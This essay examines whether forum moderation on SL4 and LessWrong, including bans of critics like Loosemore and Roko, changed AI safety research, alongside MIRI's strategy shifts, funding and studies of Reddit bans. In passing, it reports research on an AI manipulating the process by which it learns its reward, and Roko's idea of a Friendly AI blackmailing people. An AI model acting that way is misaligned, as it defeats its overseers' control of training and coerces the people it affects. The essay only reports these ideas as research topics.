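One of Pope's main targets was MIRI's comparison of AI training to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraceptives. He answered that evolution could adjust only the genes that set up a brain, not what that brain then learned over a lifetime. Developers adjust the trained network directly, in small steps, so he thought human childhood was the better comparison. His opponents could reply that children also grow up with values their parents did not intend,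 though seldom with wholly alien ones.

Yudkowsky commented that the post was long and asked Pope for his strongest point. Pope named a passage about whether current AI improves itself, and said he would most like a response to the part on evolution. Yudkowsky told him that he had misunderstood the remark about self-improvement, and didn't address the part on evolution. The post received hundreds of points, which brought Pope an audience, but Yudkowsky was not obliged to respond to his main argument. Other members responded to it at length.

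Alex Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on why ideal agents would tend to seek power, criticised the concepts that researchers use. In 2022 he argued on LessWrong that people misunderstood reinforcement learning when they assumed that a system trained on reward would seek reward. Reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded behaviour. The network may never represent that number, let alone pursue it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may end up liking to sit. Some critics agreed that reward does not have to become the goal but thought that a model clever enough to understand its own training might adopt it anyway.

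That post scored more than 300 points, and people still cite it. In 2024 Turner went further and argued that the field rested partly on confused ideas, which lobbyists were by then repeating to politicians. The 2024 critique scored lower, though still well over 100. It was also broader and angrier, so the lower score may not reflect intolerance of dissent.

Votes now carry different weights, so 364 points may represent far fewer than 364 people and can't be compared with Karnofsky's score from 2012. Pope and Turner also knew the standard arguments thoroughly and already had readers, which may have helped their scores. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, Arnold wrote that good contrarian posts usually do very well, and that people who blame their low scores on their opinions have mostly argued badly or ignored the usual rebuttals. He may be right, but the community whose fairness is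 in question also decides which posts are badly argued.

### Newcomers whom the moderators refuse

Unknown writers with unusual ideas have a harder time, and much less is known about them. One described his experience on another forum. He had submitted a post proposing life itself as the measure of whether an AI is aligned. By his account, he was first told that it was too simple, so he added detail, and then that it was too complicated, so he cut it. A moderator said he would not read the post closely enough to judge the idea and did not expect to accept any version of it as a first post. The writer tried the site's messaging service and email, and finally put his case in an open discussion thread, after which the moderators banned him. He concluded that the alignment community was closed to outside opinion.

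This is one man's account, without the moderators' side. Two people who looked at the post told him it was hard to follow, and he agreed that its order could be better. An excess of submissions would explain what he describes at least as well as hostility to his view would. His complaint about the process is stronger, because moderators who can reject a post without reading its argument can't distinguish a crank from an original thinker who writes badly.

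In 2023 the team reviewed about twenty posts and comments from newish members every day, or more than 7,000 a year. It has since made rejected posts public, with the moderators' reasons attached. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who read them to learn the rules was surprised by how many had been rejected as suspected machine writing. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many submissions are rejected, or of how often the rejected posts on AI disagreed with the site's usual views, though the public posts make such a count possible.

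## Did moderation change what researchers worked on?

The table compares how the forums treated the main critics and what became of their objections. Loosemore has three rows because his objections had different outcomes.

| Objection | Critic | Forum | Response | Other outlets and resources | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should learn human values, under government regulation | Hibbard | SL4, AGI list | Yudkowsky argued with him for years | University post, journals, conferences | Partly answered, later rediscovered |
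| The Linda experiment may not show a fallacy | Loosemore | SL4 | Yudkowsky answered, then banned him | AGI list | Answered, then excluded |
| A superintelligence would not misread its goal | Loosemore | SL4, LessWrong | The same ban; later, essays and downvotes | AGI list, a symposium, a book chapter | Answered |
| Many weak constraints are safer than one goal | Loosemore | SL4, LessWrong | Little direct reply | The same | Partly rediscovered |
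| AI without a safety proof is not very likely to be fatal | Goertzel | His blog, LessWrong | Members disputed it; the Institute's director debated him | His own lists, company and conferences | Partly answered |
| No single project will leave the rest behind | Hanson | Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky debated him; MIRI published the debate | His own blog, a professorship | Partly absorbed |
| A Friendly AI might blackmail people | Roko | LessWrong | Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject | Few | Answered and excluded |
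| The Institute's publicity does harm | multifoliaterose | LessWrong | Readers upvoted it; a fellow talked to him | Few | Partly answered |
| The Institute is badly run, and tool AI is safer | Karnofsky | LessWrong | Readers voted it to the top; the Institute replied officially | GiveWell, later a large grant-maker | Criticism of management absorbed, tool AI answered |
| Evolution is a poor model of AI training | Pope | LessWrong | Readers upvoted it; Yudkowsky did not address the point | A career in machine learning | Still disputed |

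Moderators acted against only two of these eight people, Loosemore and Roko. Like Loosemore, Hibbard disputed the Institute's theory of motivation. He stayed on SL4, but he changed the Institute's plans no more than Loosemore did. Wei Dai, whom Yudkowsky respected, says he began arguing in 2004 against the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself. Nobody removed him, and the plan lasted about another ten years. Loosemore therefore probably would not have redirected the Institute if he had stayed on SL4, although three people are too few to rule it out.

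### Signs that moderation mattered

If moderation affected research, a programme might have narrowed soon after someone was removed. An argument might have disappeared because its author had nowhere else to make it, or moderation might have delayed an idea's return.

Most of the critics in the table had somewhere else to publish, but people who gave up quietly left too little trace to be included. The cases historians can study are therefore the ones in which moderation was least likely to change what people worked on.

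Any delay caused by moderation is hard to measure without knowing how long ideas take to develop when nobody interferes. Hibbard published his two-layer design in 2004, and Christiano, Leike and their colleagues published their method of learning from human preferences in 2017. Moderation did not cause that thirteen-year gap. The gap was shorter for Loosemore's preference for networks over logical reasoners. In 2012, six years after his ban, Geoffrey Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest with a neural network, and much of the field soon adopted their approach. They had needed large sets of labelled pictures and fast graphics chips, which more argument on SL4 would not have provided.

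The ban on Roko's subject is a better candidate for a delay, because it had a known start and end and applied to the site where most of the interested people wrote. The later studies that *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites are by Beth Singler and deal with religion rather than decision theory. Someone might have published a useful analysis of blackmail between 2010 and 2015 if LessWrong had allowed it, but nobody has identified a researcher who dropped such a project.

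### MIRI's programme from 2000 to 2026

The Institute's first change of direction came before any of these removals. MIRI said in its 2024 strategy statement that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the problem, decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the organisation towards making AI safe. When Loosemore suggested in 2005 that a curious machine would lean towards compassion, he was defending something close to a belief Yudkowsky had already given up, which may help explain Yudkowsky's impatience with him.

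Research doesn't appear to have narrowed soon after Loosemore's ban. From about 2006 to 2012 the Institute mainly built communities interested in human extinction and better reasoning, including LessWrong. It narrowed its work in 2013, when it made mathematical research its main activity. That was seven years after the ban and one year after LessWrong had warmly received Karnofsky's criticism, so the order of events doesn't establish that moderation caused the change.

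The technical agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in 2014 was abstract, but it included some of what the critics had raised. It covered decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check), machines that accept correction from their makers, and machines that learn what people value. Hibbard had been writing about learned values for over a decade. Soares and Fallenstein assumed, as MIRI always had, that researchers should understand the principles of a safe mind before anyone built one. Goertzel had attacked this assumption.

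In 2017 MIRI began a second, mostly secret programme that involved more engineering. MIRI was looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. He was not referring to the 2014 agenda, which other staff were still pursuing in public.

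Some of that year's public work dealt with ordinary machine learning. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, compared eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of them for systems trained by current methods. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate, worked with Shane Legg and others at DeepMind on how a machine might manipulate the process by which it learns its reward. Yudkowsky had raised a related worry about Hibbard's design in 2006, and by 2020 researchers from both camps were writing papers about it together.

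If MIRI's leaders deprived their research of useful criticism, they more likely did so through secrecy than through bans. Loosemore and Goertzel could criticise the published theory from other forums, but no outsider could examine the project that failed. MIRI's own staff noticed the slow progress within three years, so secrecy may not have changed the result, but an outsider might have objected sooner.

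MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023 partly because of doubts about technical research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a footnote to the strategy statement, one staff member disagreed with the shift, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that it should keep substantial effort there.

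The decision soon led MIRI to part with its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the theoretical work, as it announced in its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024). A MIRI staff member explained in the comments that the leadership had too little hope in this research to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. A MIRI employee later defended the team's record, saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. By December 2025, MIRI had one communications team and one governance team (MIRI, 2025).

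MIRI's main audience is now far larger than a forum. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, reported that a congressman had held up their book in Congress that January. But some of the old complaint has survived. In the comments on the June 2024 newsletter, one reader guessed that Matthew Barnett had spent a hundred times as much effort engaging with MIRI as MIRI had spent on him, and suspected that other informed sceptics had given up. Another replied that MIRI had perhaps published more exchanges with its critics than any other organisation in the field, and should now give priority to policymakers. They disagreed about whom MIRI's staff should spend time answering, and neither mentioned bans.

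### Machine learning, new laboratories and money

The success of deep learning explains the timing of these changes much better than moderation does. In 2023, MIRI named GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among its reasons, and its failed project had sought an alternative to deep learning. People who wrote about AI risk also reacted to new models. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track which kinds of risk they discussed, and found a shift towards more tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks, so the change did not come from one camp driving out another.

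Newcomers also brought the subject to institutions that no forum owner controlled. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell introduced it to academics, most of whom considered it "very fringe" until quite recently, according to the AI professor David Krueger. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered researchers more money and computing power than a university could. Academic indifference probably limited the number of people working on AI safety far more than LessWrong's moderators did. The forums also helped create the field, since many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing influenced their decision to join it.

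In the same article, a former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering. He said it "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is only one anonymous account, but it is direct testimony that controlling publication can change research, the effect critics have attributed to the forums. A company has more control than a forum, though, because it can refuse to let its employees publish anywhere, while Loosemore could take his argument to another list the same day.

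Funding was concentrated. MIRI listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020, of which $4.38 million, or 69%, came from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records $3.4 million from that winter's appeal, including $1.8 million from about 350 individual donors. An anonymous supporter then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which was about 61% of the combined total. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has provided most of the money that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

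One large donor does not necessarily decide what researchers do. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI despite its advisers' doubts about the research, and MIRI changed direction for its own reasons. The experience of the Agent Foundations researchers after 2024 is the clearest sign that money matters. They could still post on LessWrong, where they had admirers, and no moderator silenced them. But they lost their salaries and institutional home, neither of which Loosemore had ever had from the Institute. A group that applied for money on behalf of several of them received only relatively small amounts, and individuals kept looking for their own grants.

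Funding may also help explain which new subjects became popular. One was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. The subject may also have attracted people because it seemed promising, and his remark isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

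### Reddit's bans of 2015

The best-known study of what a ban does is about Reddit, a very different setting. In 2015 Reddit closed a forum for mocking fat people and another for racist abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared 22,211 members of the first and 3,347 of the second with the same number of other Reddit users. It matched each member with someone who posted in similar forums and whose account had a similar age, karma and number of posts.

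After the ban, 21.2% of the first forum's members stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of their controls. If the members would otherwise have left at the same rate as the controls, the ban drove out roughly 2,400 people. The effect on the second forum was smaller, at 19.3% compared with 15.7%, but more of its members deleted their accounts.

To study those who stayed, the researchers built a list of hateful words typical of the two forums and used a method called difference-in-differences. If T is how often the banned forum's members used these words and C is how often the controls did, the estimated effect of the ban is:

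(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Subtracting the controls' change removes the effect of site-wide changes. Before the ban, members of the first forum used about 13 more hateful words per 10,000 than their controls, and afterwards about one more. For members of the second, the gap fell from about 40 to about 8. Many of them moved to other parts of Reddit, but hateful language did not rise significantly there.

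The authors concluded that the ban "worked for Reddit" but probably did not make the internet less hateful. They found 1,536 usernames from the first forum on a rival site, Voat, where groups with the same purpose were active. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021), another study of Reddit, describes the wider evidence on banning communities as partial and mixed.

These results fit what happened to Loosemore, who left one list and carried on elsewhere. But Reddit closed whole communities, whereas Yudkowsky banned one person. Researchers can also count the kind of speech Reddit wanted to stop by looking for particular words, while an objection to a theory of motivation can be phrased in any words. Less abuse is good for a site, but less criticism may leave its members with a mistake that nobody points out.

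The method would still help test the claim that SL4 lost members in disgust after the 2006 ban. Suppose SL4's traffic fell from 300 messages a month to 180, while a similar list's fell from 300 to 260. The estimated loss from the ban would be 80 messages a month. But if some of SL4's members had moved to the other list, their messages would have raised its figure and made the estimate too high. People reportedly moved to one of Goertzel's lists, so his lists are poor controls.

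### AI safety as a community

Sociologists have paid more attention to how the field attracts people than to whom it removes. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. The student later notices how much the same community influences companies and governments.

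A forum could influence research without banning anyone. If people who find the dominant framing persuasive stay and apply for jobs, while those who find it silly leave, employers who recruit there will hire from the first group. Moderation might contribute a little by setting the tone, but the subject and the essays would mostly determine who stays. This is the most plausible way for the forums to have affected research, but the table of critics can't be used to test it.

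The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue also included the argument that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science. So moving the debate from forums to academic journals would not necessarily have freed it from the influence of people with a stake in the answer.

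When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were about its readability, its formatting and who had written it. Another response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), accepts that a close community may end up thinking alike. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and let outsiders check their claims. The code would help a critic examine MIRI's private work, but it would not require anyone to read the criticism.

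Transformer argues more specifically that the many researchers who share homes, offices and funders, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, may mistake groupthink for truth. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and "rediscover" existing methods, though nobody had banned the earlier researchers from anything. Ideas can be rediscovered late and without credit just because the people who need them read something else, so the rediscoveries in the table are weak evidence against the moderators.

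Moderation arguably matters more for policy than for research. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one commenter defended posting on forums because the posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. Another replied that this was not necessarily good, because random readers judge blog posts, whereas experts judge papers. If officials pick up ideas from forums, a rule that hides an objection from LessWrong's readers might also hide it from a government, even if researchers could easily find it elsewhere.

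### What data could decide it

Nobody seems to have published citation or survey data that separates the effect of moderation from the other explanations. Citations would be limited evidence, because researchers seldom cite mailing lists and may cite a paper only to dismiss it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives similar reasons for studying who writes papers together instead of who cites whom. Its network excludes everyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of the authors and keeps 4,564. Such a network would miss critics who published only once or only posted on forums.

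Interviews could reach some of these people. Between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. A survey about moderation would need narrower questions, such as whether respondents had ever dropped a subject, what they had feared, and whether they had pursued it elsewhere. It would also have to find people who had left the field, since those who stayed are the least likely to have been put off.

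LessWrong's automatic test for machine-written text offers a better experiment than any of the old bans, because posts that score just above and just below the rejection limit should be much alike apart from the rejection. A researcher with the moderators' data could follow both groups of authors for a few years and compare how many kept writing about AI, and on what subjects. Authors who rewrote a rejected post and got it through would still have to count as rejected, or they would distort the comparison.
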